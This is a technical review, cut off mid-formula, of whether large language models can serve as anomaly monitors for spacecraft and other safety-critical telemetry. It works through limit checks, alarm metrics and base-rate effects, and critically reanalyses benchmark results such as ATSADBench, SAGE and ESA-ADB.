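# Language models as monitors for safety-critical systems: the evidence and the requirements for deployment

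## What a monitor does and how its alarms are judged

A monitor is a component that observes a system and raises an alarm, or triggers a fallback, when the system misbehaves. Satellites, aircraft, drones and hospital patients all have monitors. Most of these follow rules that people wrote by hand, but a learned monitor learns its behaviour from training data. Researchers have recently begun to try large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as monitors. Whether a language model is suitable depends on what the monitor has to do.

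A satellite sends its operators a stream of sensor readings and status values, called telemetry. The usual automatic check is the out-of-limits check. Engineers set an upper and a lower threshold for a sensor, and a reading beyond either one triggers an alarm. Somebody then looks at the sensor and decides what to do. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) describes two refinements in use at the European Space Agency (ESA). A soft limit inside the hard one gives an earlier warning, and the thresholds can change with an instrument's working mode. According to *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the method has lasted because it takes very little computation, suits nearly any sensor and is easy to understand.

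### Faults that a limit check misses

The thermostat on ESA's XMM-Newton satellite worked the same way for ten years. In mid-May 2009 the temperature at the top of its cycle began to drop, which narrowed the swings and kept the readings further from the limits than healthy ones. Martínez Heras and Donati call this faulty behaviour "more in limits" than before. Then the thermostat stopped closing at the right point, and the temperature sank to almost 22 degrees without triggering an alarm. The alarm came on 13 July, at 21.25 degrees, two months after the trouble began.

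An anomaly is a departure from normal operation that operators would want to know about. Hundman and colleagues sort anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single value far from the usual ones. A contextual anomaly is a value that would be ordinary at another moment. A collective anomaly is a sequence that is odd as a whole, even though each value in it is ordinary. Limit checks are good at catching point anomalies. The thermostat's shrinking cycle was a collective anomaly, and someone would have had to look at the plot to catch it in May. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) report in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* that engineers still usually find the subtler anomalies by hand, which is very expensive and leads to mistakes.

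Some faults show up only in how the readings from different sensors relate to each other. When the Space Shuttle Columbia launched on its last flight in 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing about 82 seconds after lift-off. Controllers noticed nothing in the telemetry until re-entry, when a brake-line temperature rose slightly about seven minutes before the vehicle broke up. In *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, Iverson (2005) later analysed the launch data with a program that learns which combinations of sensor values occur in normal flights. The program then measures how far new readings are from the nearest such combination. Iverson trained it on ten earlier Columbia flights, using four temperature sensors in each wing. Soon after the foam strike, the left wing's deviation rose to nearly three times the right wing's.

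Iverson did this after the accident, knowing where the damage was. The result proves that the evidence was in the telemetry, but not that controllers watching many such programs at once would have picked this one out and acted on it. The same uncertainty applies to a later success with the Space Station version of the software. A NASA notice, *AMISS certified for ISS*, reports that it found signs in archived data that a unit was degrading several months before operators took it out of service. It is harder to tell how common such faults are. In one of the ESA missions that Kotowski and colleagues annotated, 164 of 196 events involved more than one channel, but such an event may still cross a limit in one of them.

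### Monitors that advise and monitors that act

The Space Station's control room has used Iverson's method on the four large gyroscopes that steer the station. The program combines 13 values for each gyroscope and reports how far the combination is from normal, as Iverson, Martin and colleagues describe in *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (2012). It is an advisory monitor, meaning that it informs a person, in this case a flight controller, who decides what to do.

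A monitor can alert operators or act automatically. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes both kinds for NASA's Carruthers observatory. The ground monitor notifies the on-call operators when a reading violates a limit. The onboard monitor makes the spacecraft turn towards the Sun and roll slowly when a reading passes a critical limit. If that is not enough, the spacecraft enters a safe mode with its scientific payload off.

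The difference between advisory and automatic monitors matters most when an alarm is wrong. A false alarm from an advisory monitor distracts somebody, while one from an automatic monitor triggers an unnecessary action, which may do harm. During a Shuttle launch in 1985, both temperature readings on a pump in one of the three main engines went above the red line 5 minutes and 43 seconds after lift-off, and the engine shut down. NASA's *STS 51 F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* calls the shutdown, which forced the programme's first "abort to orbit", premature. An advisory monitor could hardly have done that job, since a person needs time to read an alarm and believe it, but automatic action also made an error more serious.

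### Counting right and wrong alarms

Some evaluations score a monitor on each reading, and others on whole events. Scoring by window is the simplest to follow. A window is a short stretch of telemetry on which the monitor gives one verdict, and each verdict has one of four outcomes. The invented counts below are for a monitor that judged 1,000 windows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
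| Anomalous windows | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
| Normal windows | 24 false positives | 956 true negatives | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of real anomalies that the monitor detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal windows that the monitor wrongly flags, here 24 of 980, or 2.4%. Precision and the false-positive rate both concern false alarms, and people often confuse them, but in this example the precision seems poor while the false-positive rate seems excellent.

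This monitor's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, is 97.2%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 98%. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. This monitor's F1 score is 0.53. F1 ignores true negatives and weights precision and recall equally, though operators may consider one more important than the other. Kotowski and colleagues use the F0.5 score, 1.25PR / (0.25P + R), which gives more weight to precision and is 0.44 for this monitor.

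Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold increases recall but reduces precision. Hundman and colleagues recount that on the Shuttle flight STS-115, two NASA programs detected every anomaly that the engineers had identified, but also flagged many events that were not anomalies.

Many of these false positives have harmless and even predictable causes. One is a rare nominal event, an unusual but planned or expected change such as a commanded manoeuvre, which looks like a fault to a program that has not processed one before. Limit checks also raise alarms for routine events. Martínez Heras and Donati mention a receiver setting that goes out of limits whenever a ground station gains or loses the satellite's signal, which causes two expected alarms on every pass.

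### What a false-positive rate means in a day's work

A satellite monitor that gives one verdict every 10 seconds gives 8,640 a day. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, or some 31,500 a year. The satellite might have roughly eight real anomalies a year, in line with the 118 that Kotowski and colleagues count over 14 years of one mission. Even if the monitor catches all eight, an operator has to check nearly 4,000 alarms for each real anomaly.

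Cutting false alarms to one a month requires a false-positive rate of about 4 in a million. Even then, there are twelve false alarms a year against eight real ones, so precision is 40% at best.

The general relation is Bayes' rule. With recall r, false-positive rate f, and a share b of windows that are anomalous (the base rate),

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The monitor in the table has r = 0.8 and f = 0.024. Its precision is 40% when 2% of windows are anomalous, but it would be 97% if half were. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set that is 50% anomalous. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in orbit. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, provided that the normal data in the test resembles normal data in service.

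In computer security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector of break-ins, however many break-ins it catches. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of what counted as a "low" false-alarm rate. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes the same problem in the inspection of physical structures with image-recognition software, where people expect an alarm from an apparently accurate system to be probably true and forget how rarely the thing it detects occurs.

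Counting by windows can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose each of the eight yearly anomalies lasts eleven hours, so that about 1% of all windows are anomalous. With full recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, about half of the flagged windows are true alarms. The operators still get 86 false alarms a day, with only eight anomalies a year to find. To them, an eleven-hour anomaly is a single event, so it makes more sense to count events.

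The calculation treats verdicts as independent, but whatever causes an error in one window is usually still present in the next. When Liu and colleagues ran a language model over telemetry from a real satellite failure, its false alarms before the fault came in two unbroken runs of 37 and 19 seconds. An operator would have experienced two interruptions, while a count of 10-second windows would give five or six. The example satellite's 86 false alarms a day may therefore amount to only 20 or 30 separate episodes, which is still far too many to be workable.

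Dependence between verdicts also makes it less effective to wait for three flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm. If verdicts were independent, this rule would reduce an error rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, or about three false alarms a year. But a run of 37 seconds is long enough to fill three 10-second windows and pass the filter. The rule helps against isolated glitches, but it delays every true alarm by 20 seconds. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned monitor at the German Aerospace Center that uses a similar rule, giving high priority only to deviations that persist across neighbouring windows. Its windows for satellites in low orbit last an hour and a half and start every half hour. Each therefore shares two thirds of its data with the next, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than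 agreement between windows with no shared data. After three years of service, the team's main aim was still to reduce false positives. The same dependence weakens tests, since a million windows from one quiet month provide far less evidence than a million separate trials.

### Right, in time, believed

Liu and colleagues judge alarms by their correctness, timeliness and credibility (whether people will believe them). These are good criteria for judging any monitor.

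Timeliness means alarm latency, the delay between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm. Liu and colleagues count it in windows, so the actual delay depends on how far apart the windows are. Two windows are 20 seconds on the example satellite and an hour on the German system. The tolerable delay depends on the fault. The German monitor runs once a day on archived data, which would have been quick enough for XMM-Newton's thermostat but too slow to be useful for a Shuttle engine.

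They measure credibility by the longest unbroken run of alarms during an anomaly, as a share of the anomaly's length, reasoning that a steady alarm is easier to trust than a flickering one. This measure is sensible but incomplete, because a monitor that sounded its alarm all the time would score perfectly on both latency and steadiness. Both scores are informative only alongside the false-positive rate. Whether engineers believe an alarm also depends on the monitor's record and on whether the alarm comes with a reason. Hundman and colleagues point out that an alarm that gives no insight into the nature of the problem is of limited value to engineers.

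Language models are appealing as monitors because they need no training on the particular signal. By contrast, Hundman and colleagues trained a separate model for every telemetry channel, and the German monitor typically needs a year of past data for each parameter, on satellites that may have tens of thousands of parameters. In *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?*, Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) turned sensor readings into text and either prompted a model to list the anomalous values or had it forecast the next values and compared the forecast with the actual readings. A model trained on a great deal of text might also bring general knowledge of how batteries or gyroscopes fail, and it can produce a written explanation of its verdict. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System…* (2026) gives an example in which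 a model's output describes a charging current of 2.226 amperes as within the permitted range and consistent with a battery charging in sunlight. Such an explanation helps an operator check the verdict, but a wrong verdict can come with an equally fluent explanation. The training advantage is also shrinking. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a conventional detector that starts work in a mission's second month, with no labelled faults. In the 2024 experiments of Alnegheimish and colleagues, the best purpose-built detectors still performed 30% better than the language models.

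## Language models tested on satellite faults

The most direct evidence on language models as spacecraft monitors comes from ATSADBench, a benchmark published in January 2026 by Liu and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Control Engineering and Peking University. The benchmark simulates faults in two sensors that a satellite uses to control its orientation. The star sensor works out the orientation from the positions of stars, and the gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is turning.

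### The simulated faults

Each simulation runs for 2,000 seconds, with a fault in the last 500, and the telemetry has two readings a second. Let x(t) be the reading that a healthy sensor would give at time t, and y(t) the reading that the faulty sensor gives. The benchmark has three kinds of fault:

- a frozen value, y(t) = x(t₁), where t₁ is the moment the fault begins, so the sensor keeps repeating one reading;
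- a constant offset, y(t) = x(t) + b;
- a growing drift, y(t) = x(t) + δ(t), where the error δ changes over time.

A limit check can miss all three, because a frozen or slightly shifted reading may still be an ordinary value.

The nine tasks cover three kinds of fault in three settings, and each task has one star-sensor run and one gyroscope run. In the first setting, the model receives a single signal. In the other two, it receives many signals at once, and the fault is either inside or outside the control loop. A fault is inside the loop when the satellite is steering by the faulty sensor. If a star sensor freezes, for example, the control software may issue wrong commands and fire the thrusters continuously, and the error spreads to other signals. A fault outside the loop is in a backup sensor that nothing depends on, so the other signals stay normal.

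The published data counts are inconsistent, since nine tasks of 8,000 readings make 72,000 but the stated total is 108,000. The 50% share of anomalous readings in the test set is the important number for interpreting the results, and it agrees with the simulations. Eighteen runs with 500 seconds of fault each, at two readings a second, give 18,000 anomalous readings, half of the 36,000 in the test set.

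### Marking anomalies or forecasting the signal

In 2024, Alnegheimish and colleagues used a program called SigLLM to turn sensor readings into text. It shifts the readings so that none is negative, rounds them, drops the decimal point and cuts the series into windows. The readings 0.2437, 0.3087, 0.002 and 0.462 become "244,309,2,462". For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the program also puts spaces between the digits, because that model otherwise splits long numbers into arbitrary chunks.

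SigLLM's direct method prompts the model to list the anomalous values in a window. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, listed far too many. Alnegheimish and colleagues therefore took ten answers for each window and kept only the readings that appeared in enough of the answers. They also discarded the results for windows where the model repeatedly flagged more than half of the values. Even with both filters, average precision over 11 datasets was only 22% for Mistral and 16% for GPT-3.5.

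In the forecast method, the model only continues the series, and an ordinary program flags any forecast error more than four standard deviations from the average. This method raised Mistral's average F1 score from 0.22 to 0.53. On the test's two sets of NASA spacecraft telemetry, Mistral scored 0.43, while the best conventional detector scored 0.59 on one and 0.82 on the other.

It makes sense that forecasting works better, since language models learn to continue sequences and nothing in their training defines what a satellite operator would consider abnormal. The forecast method also uses a threshold to decide what counts as abnormal, and engineers can adjust it if there are too many false alarms.

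The models of 2024 were weak by later standards. Liu and colleagues tried both methods on two much larger open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, neither of which had been trained on the satellite's signals. They compared these with three conventional detectors trained on normal data. Two, TFMAE and Sub-Adjacent, are neural networks that learn what normal windows look like. The third, GCAD, learns which signals help to predict which others.

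### F1 scores and the monitor that always alarms

The table gives average F1 scores, counted per reading. The last two rows are calculated from the 50% ratio and do not appear in the paper.

| | One signal | Many signals, outside the loop | Many signals, inside the loop | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, direct | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
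| DeepSeek-V3, forecast | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3, forecast | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Sub-Adjacent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TFMAE | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Flags every reading | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flags half the readings at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Forecasting beat the direct method here too, by 14 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 20 for Qwen3. GCAD was far ahead when tested on many signals together. It did badly on single signals, where there are no relations between signals to learn, and scored zero on the frozen-value fault.

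The last two rows come from a short calculation. Suppose that a monitor ignores the data and flags a share a of the readings at random. Half of all readings are anomalous, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is a, and

F1 = 2 · 0.5 · a / (0.5 + a) = a / (0.5 + a).

A monitor that flags every reading (a = 1) scores 0.667, which is higher than the best language model's average of 0.613 and the scores of two of the three conventional detectors. Qwen3's direct score of 0.33 is what a monitor would get by flagging a quarter of the readings at random.

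This means that F1 scores around 0.6 on this test set are no evidence of skill. The language models may still have detected some faults, since a monitor that flags selectively can be more informative than one that always alarms, even with a lower F1 score. Both models did better on the single-signal forecasts, averaging 0.71, and Qwen3 reached 0.97 on growing drift.

Liu and colleagues examined the outputs and concluded that scores fell with many signals because the models mistook normal fluctuations in the other signals for anomalies. Window length is another possible cause, which they do not discuss. They chose the lengths that had worked best in preliminary trials, and the windows for one signal were 50 times as long as those for many. The direct method used 250 seconds of data for one signal but only 5 seconds for many, and the forecast method used 500 seconds and 10 seconds.

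Short inputs are a particular problem for forecasting. Ten seconds after a constant offset begins, every reading in a 10-second input is offset. A model that continues the series well will then forecast the faulty values, and the error that should trigger the alarm disappears. A frozen signal is even easier to forecast. The alarm would therefore sound when a fault begins and then stop, even if the fault continues. A test on single signals with 10-second inputs would help to separate the two explanations, which need different remedies.

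### Accuracy, latency and contiguity of alarms

Operators act on alarms rather than individual readings, so Liu and colleagues also scored the models by window. They counted a window as flagged when the model marked more than a set number of its readings, and then calculated three measures.

Alarm accuracy is ordinary accuracy, counted over windows:

alarm accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN),

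where the letters stand for true and false positives and negatives.

Liu and colleagues define alarm latency only in words, as an average over faults. If fault n starts in window sₙ and the first alarm comes in window aₙ, their scores fit the formula

alarm latency = (1/N) Σ (aₙ − sₙ + 1),

which gives a latency of 1 to an alarm in the very first anomalous window. The definition has no value for a fault that the monitor never flags.

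Alarm contiguity is their measure of credibility, based on the longest unbroken run of alarms. If fault n lasts from window sₙ to window eₙ, and run i of its alarms lasts from αᵢ to βᵢ, then

alarm contiguity = (1/N) Σ maxᵢ (βᵢ − αᵢ) / (eₙ − sₙ).

In the next table of results, where a cell has two figures, the first is for faults outside the control loop and the second is for faults inside it. The latencies in seconds and the coin-flip column are again calculations from the published window settings, not results from the paper.

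| Signals and method | Time between windows | Model | Alarm accuracy | Latency, windows | Latency, seconds | Contiguity | Contiguity of coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, direct | 50 s | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 208 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| One, direct | 50 s | Qwen3 | 0.45 | 2.33 | 117 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Many, direct | 5 s | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49, 0.49 | 1.83, 1.17 | 9, 6 | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.06 |
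| Many, direct | 5 s | Qwen3 | 0.51, 0.48 | 1.83, 1.33 | 9, 7 | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.06 |
| One, forecast | 10 s | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| One, forecast | 10 s | Qwen3 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Many, forecast | 2.5 s | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56, 0.57 | 2.50, 1.83 | 6, 5 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Many, forecast | 2.5 s | Qwen3 | 0.41, 0.47 | 1.17, 1.33 | 3, 3 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.03 |

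On many signals, alarm accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.57 and contiguity averaged about 0.06. Liu and colleagues call this nearly equivalent to random guessing. They are more positive about latency, which averaged 1.22 windows across all settings for Qwen3's forecasts.

Latency should also be compared with chance. A monitor that flips a fair coin for each window takes, on average, 1/0.5 = 2 anomalous windows to raise its first alarm. One that raises an alarm at random in 80% of windows takes 1.25, about the same as Qwen3's average. Each figure in the table is an average over only six faults (three kinds in two sensors), so a fair coin's average would typically fall between about 1.4 and 2.6 windows.

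Random alarms also earn a contiguity score above zero. In n coin flips, the longest run of heads is about log₂ n − 0.67. A 500-second fault contains 100 windows of 5 seconds, so the longest run would be about 6 windows and the contiguity about 0.06. The models' direct scores on many signals, 0.07 to 0.09, are hardly better, and raising alarms at random in 60% of windows would give about 0.08. The chance score is higher on a single signal because a fault there contains only ten windows. Coin flips would give 0.28, compared with the models' direct scores of 0.37 and 0.22.

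The forecasts on a single signal are the one clear success. Their accuracy is about 0.7 and their contiguity five to seven times the chance level. How useful that would be in operation depends on the false-positive rate, which Liu and colleagues do not report, though their accuracy figures limit what it can be. If half of the windows were anomalous, as half of the readings were, then

alarm accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2,

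where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. An accuracy of 0.71 then means that r − f = 0.42. A model that caught 80% of the anomalous windows would wrongly flag 38% of the normal ones. At one verdict every 10 seconds, that is about 3,300 false flags a day for a single signal. A model with no false alarms at all would miss 58% of the anomalous windows. The benchmark that Kotowski and colleagues made for ESA gives extra weight to precision for this reason, while none of the three alarm measures counts false alarms separately.

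Converting the latencies from windows to seconds changes their order. DeepSeek-V3's forecasts have a latency of 2.50 windows on many signals outside the loop, and 1.17 windows on a single signal. Windows are four times as frequent with many signals, so the delay there is 6 seconds, compared with 12 seconds on a single signal. The direct method on a single signal is by far the slowest, at two to three and a half minutes.

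These figures exclude the time the model takes to compute its answer. In the forecast method, windows of many signals arrive every 2.5 seconds. If the model takes longer than that to answer, the monitor falls further and further behind unless several copies share the work. In 2024, SigLLM took about 5 seconds for one window.

### Worked examples and retrieved data

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of giving the models some information about the satellite. One was few-shot learning, which means putting worked examples in the prompt. The direct prompt included one normal sequence and three invented faults, each with an explanation. The forecast prompt included only the normal sequence, so that examples of faults would not distort the forecasts.

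With the direct method, the examples seemed to greatly improve F1 and contiguity scores, but not alarm accuracy. If the published changes are in percentage points, as they appear to be, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.58 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.33 to 0.62 for Qwen3. Contiguity rose even more, from 0.17 to 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.12 to 0.73 for Qwen3. Alarm accuracy fell by 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by a fraction of a point for Qwen3.

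More frequent alarms would produce this pattern. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a contiguity of 1, an F1 score of 0.667 and an accuracy of 0.5. By the formula above, flagging 80% of the readings at random gives an F1 score of 0.62. The examples probably made the models more likely to raise an alarm without making them better at distinguishing faults from normal operation.

The effect on the forecast method was mixed. Qwen3 gained about 4 points on F1 and alarm accuracy, but its first alarm came 0.7 windows later. DeepSeek-V3 lost about 9 points on both measures.

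The other technique was retrieval, which found the window in the normal training data most similar to the one being tested and added it to the prompt. Adding it changed F1 by between −5 and +2 points, except for Qwen3 with the direct method, which gained 15.5 points while its alarm accuracy fell slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could not extract knowledge of the satellite from a stretch of normal numbers. An engineer would also learn little from such numbers without knowing what the signals were and how they depended on each other. Liu and colleagues propose adding these dependencies to the prompt or training the model on telemetry, but tested neither.

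### A replay of the July 2022 failure

On 12 July 2022, a gyroscope failed on a satellite in orbit. The gyroscope was inside the control loop, so the error spread through the attitude control system and eventually caused structural damage. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3 with the forecast method on 2,000 seconds of the satellite's telemetry. The data contained 45 signals, and the fault started halfway through.

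Qwen3 raised an alarm as soon as the fault began in all three versions of the test. The versions differed in the 1,000 normal seconds before it:

- Without any help, Qwen3 raised the two false alarms of 37 and 19 seconds, which together cover 5.6% of the normal time. Two in under 17 minutes would be about 170 a day.
- With a worked example, it raised none. Its alarm accuracy was 0.95, its latency 1 window and its contiguity 0.52.
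- With retrieval, it raised a false alarm that lasted from second 240 to second 499, or 26% of the normal time.

The replay is encouraging because it used real data and Qwen3 did far better than in the simulations, where its forecasts had an accuracy of 0.47 on the comparable tasks. This may be because a failure violent enough to break the satellite is easier to see than the simulated faults. Liu and colleagues did not run GCAD or a limit check on the same data, so it is unclear whether Qwen3 found anything a simpler monitor would have missed.

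The false alarms are harder to interpret. The worked example removed them and the retrieved window made them last more than four times as long, although both consisted of normal data. An operator could not have known beforehand which to choose. In the simulations, the worked example had improved Qwen3's accuracy by only 4 points, which was a weak hint. A thousand seconds without a false alarm is also a very short record for a monitor that has to run for years.

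The replay also shows a weakness in the contiguity measure. Qwen3 got 95% of the windows right, but its contiguity was only 0.52. A single missed window in the middle of a fault cuts the score from 1 to about 0.5, although an operator who had already seen the alarm would hardly notice the gap.

### Newer models on other data

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 date from the spring of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Liu and colleagues left out closed models such as the GPT series because they could not run them on their own computers, and aerospace confidentiality rules forbid sending telemetry to an outside company's servers. Several tests from 2026 give an idea of what newer models can do, though mostly on other kinds of data.

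One approach is to show the model a plot instead of a list of numbers. *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (Zhou, 2024) found that language models understood time series better as images than as text, but found no evidence that they could understand subtle real-world anomalies. *Tiny but Trusted* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on plots of 740 real and synthetic series from public collections. Grok-4-Fast found 242 of the 759 anomalies and raised 837 false alarms. Llama 4 Maverick found 442 and raised 1,128 false alarms, so its precision was 28%. One detector built on GPT-4o raised 5,621 false alarms.

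The same team then trained a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2,576 other series with explanations of their anomalies. Its precision rose from 22% to 72%, and its recall from 68% to 76%. Training on the positions of the anomalies alone, without the explanations, raised precision to only 57%. A small model that an operator could run in-house can therefore improve a lot, but it needs training on labelled examples, which language models were supposed to make unnecessary.

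These numbers have two limitations. Nearly every series in the test contained exactly one anomaly, so the test cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm over months of healthy data. The ranking also depends on which collection of series is used. Isolation forest, a standard statistical detector, beat Llama 4 Maverick on the 740 series, with an F1 score of 0.48 to Llama's 0.38, but lost on a second collection, 0.13 to 0.49.

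The 2026 test most like spacecraft monitoring used telemetry from storage servers. For *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) made 215 recordings of a storage system, each 18 hours long with 171 signals. They deliberately caused a failure in 132 of them, for example by disconnecting a disk, cutting a server off from the network or killing a process. The other 83 were normal. They gave each recording to versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Grok in a single call, as summary statistics, an image with 171 small plots, or a written description of that image.

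Most of the models reported an anomaly in nearly every recording, whichever form the data took, so their false-positive rate was close to 100%. Grok instead judged most recordings normal. Even the best of the models named an affected signal in under 5% of cases and gave the right time for the anomaly in 12%. When Stanzione and colleagues told them that there was an anomaly and which components it affected, the models' accuracy on the time rose by only 14 percentage points on average.

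A single call with 171 signals is a crude way to use a language model, and Stanzione and colleagues present it as a baseline for others to improve on. They suggest analysing the signals one by one or working in several stages. Their result still agrees with ATSADBench that current models handle many signals badly when given only a prompt, and that their typical mistake is to flag normal variation as a fault.

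Working in stages does help on single signals. In *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built SAGE, in which six copies of a language model share the work. Four look for different kinds of anomaly, such as isolated spikes or changes in a repeating pattern, and each can run ordinary statistical programs on the original numbers. A fifth weighs their findings and decides what to flag, and a sixth writes a report. The prompts include a warning that usually fewer than 5% of readings are anomalous and that an empty list is a normal answer.

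Kang and colleagues tested SAGE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three collections of single signals from websites and computer systems, one of them partly synthetic. SAGE's average F1 score, calculated over individual readings, was 0.66. They also re-ran SigLLM, a method from 2024, with the same model, and it scored 0.31. Isolation forest scored 0.41, so replacing SigLLM's original model with a much stronger one was not enough to make it competitive.

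Much of SAGE's advantage came from the statistical programs. Without them, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.35 on the Yahoo collection, but only from 0.58 to 0.56 on another collection. A simple conventional method, which removes a signal's trend and regular cycle and examines what is left, averaged 0.53 by itself. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether an ordinary program could combine the same statistical evidence as well as the language model did.

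SAGE's performance also depended heavily on the language model it used. The average fell to 0.48 with GPT-5.1 and to 0.43 with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The open model's score is more relevant to a satellite operator who cannot send telemetry to an outside company, and it is below the 0.46 scored by the best conventional neural network in the test.

Speed is a further obstacle. SAGE took about 80 seconds for each window of 400 readings with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 34 seconds with GPT-5.1 and 481 seconds with Qwen3.5-27B on four data-centre GPUs. Kang and colleagues consider a delay of 80 seconds unsuitable where operators need a response within seconds. At ATSADBench's rate of two readings a second, each window takes 200 seconds to arrive, so the Qwen version could not keep up with a single signal. The Claude version could, but monitoring 45 signals, as in the 2022 failure, would need 18 copies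 running in parallel.

Kang and colleagues propose using a fast conventional detector to pick out suspicious windows and pass only those to the language model. The language model would then process less data, but it could not catch faults that the detector missed. They have not yet tested this arrangement. A language model can also write the code for a conventional detector in advance, as in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), so that no language model has to run during monitoring.

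## What spacecraft operators ask of a monitor

Spacecraft operators do not consider false alarms and missed faults equally bad, although the F1 score weights them equally. Kotowski and colleagues published the ESA-ADB benchmark in 2024 after working with engineers at ESA's operations centre. It combines real telemetry from two satellites with scoring rules that follow the engineers' priorities. These rules can serve as requirements for any monitor, including a language model.

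### The telemetry and its labels

Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events in 14 years of data. Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events in three and a half years, so a monitor that flagged every unusual event would raise about 20 false alarms for each real anomaly. ESA stretched both timelines by an undisclosed factor to hide the satellites' identities, so anomalies were more frequent than these figures suggest.

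The two missions together have 176 channels and 1.55 billion readings. A detector has to find anomalies in 105 of the channels and can use the others, such as counters and status flags, as background.

Labelling the data took several rounds because the engineers' anomaly reports gave only approximate times, listed only a few of the affected channels, and often left out well-known events. The team went through all the signals again and ran detectors over them, which turned up events that people had overlooked. Kotowski and colleagues accept that some labels are still wrong.

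Some labels depend on what the operators intended. A reset that they commanded is a rare nominal event, while the same reset without a command is an anomaly. The two can look identical in the telemetry, so a monitor needs the record of commands to tell them apart. ESA-ADB includes that record, with 821 types of command, but replaces the names of all commands and channels with numbers, so a language model could not apply general knowledge of batteries or gyroscopes to the data. The benchmark can therefore show how well a language model reads the numerical data, but not whether it could use a mission's documents to recognise a planned event.

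### Five priorities, in order

The engineers ranked what they want from a monitor:

1. It raises no false alarms and finds the anomalies that exist.
2. It names the affected subsystems, and then the affected channels.
3. It raises one alarm per anomaly.
4. It gets the starting time right.
5. It marks the whole duration of an anomaly, and any false detections are at least close to a real one.

The first priority on this list where two detectors differ determines which one ranks higher. The team therefore did not have to choose weights for the five priorities, and a detector with many false alarms cannot make up for them by doing well on the other priorities. False alarms come first because they take time to resolve and discourage operators from using the monitor at all. For the same reason, engineers would much rather have an incomplete list of channels than a long one full of irrelevant channels.

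Operators give the monitor's speed low priority because a control centre usually receives telemetry in batches, when the satellite passes a ground station. A few minutes' delay in the software matters little when they have already waited hours for the data.

Kotowski and colleagues also list nine technical requirements. Two are mandatory. The monitor must give a yes-or-no verdict, because operators cannot tell from a score alone whether to act, and it must be able to process data as they arrive. The other seven are recommendations, such as learning how channels depend on each other, coping with irregular sampling and running on a single good PC. The monitor should also stop raising alarms for a type of planned event after the first occurrence. None of the 20 detectors the team checked could explicitly learn planned events or handle irregular sampling.

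### Scoring whole events

For the first priority, the benchmark counts events instead of readings. Each anomaly counts once, however long it lasts, and is detected if any alarm overlaps it. An alarm that overlaps no anomaly counts as one false alarm.

Simple event counting has a loophole. A monitor that never stops sounding produces a single endless alarm, which overlaps every anomaly, so its precision and recall are both perfect. The benchmark closes the loophole with a correction:

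precision = TP / (TP + FP) × (share of normal time with no alarm),

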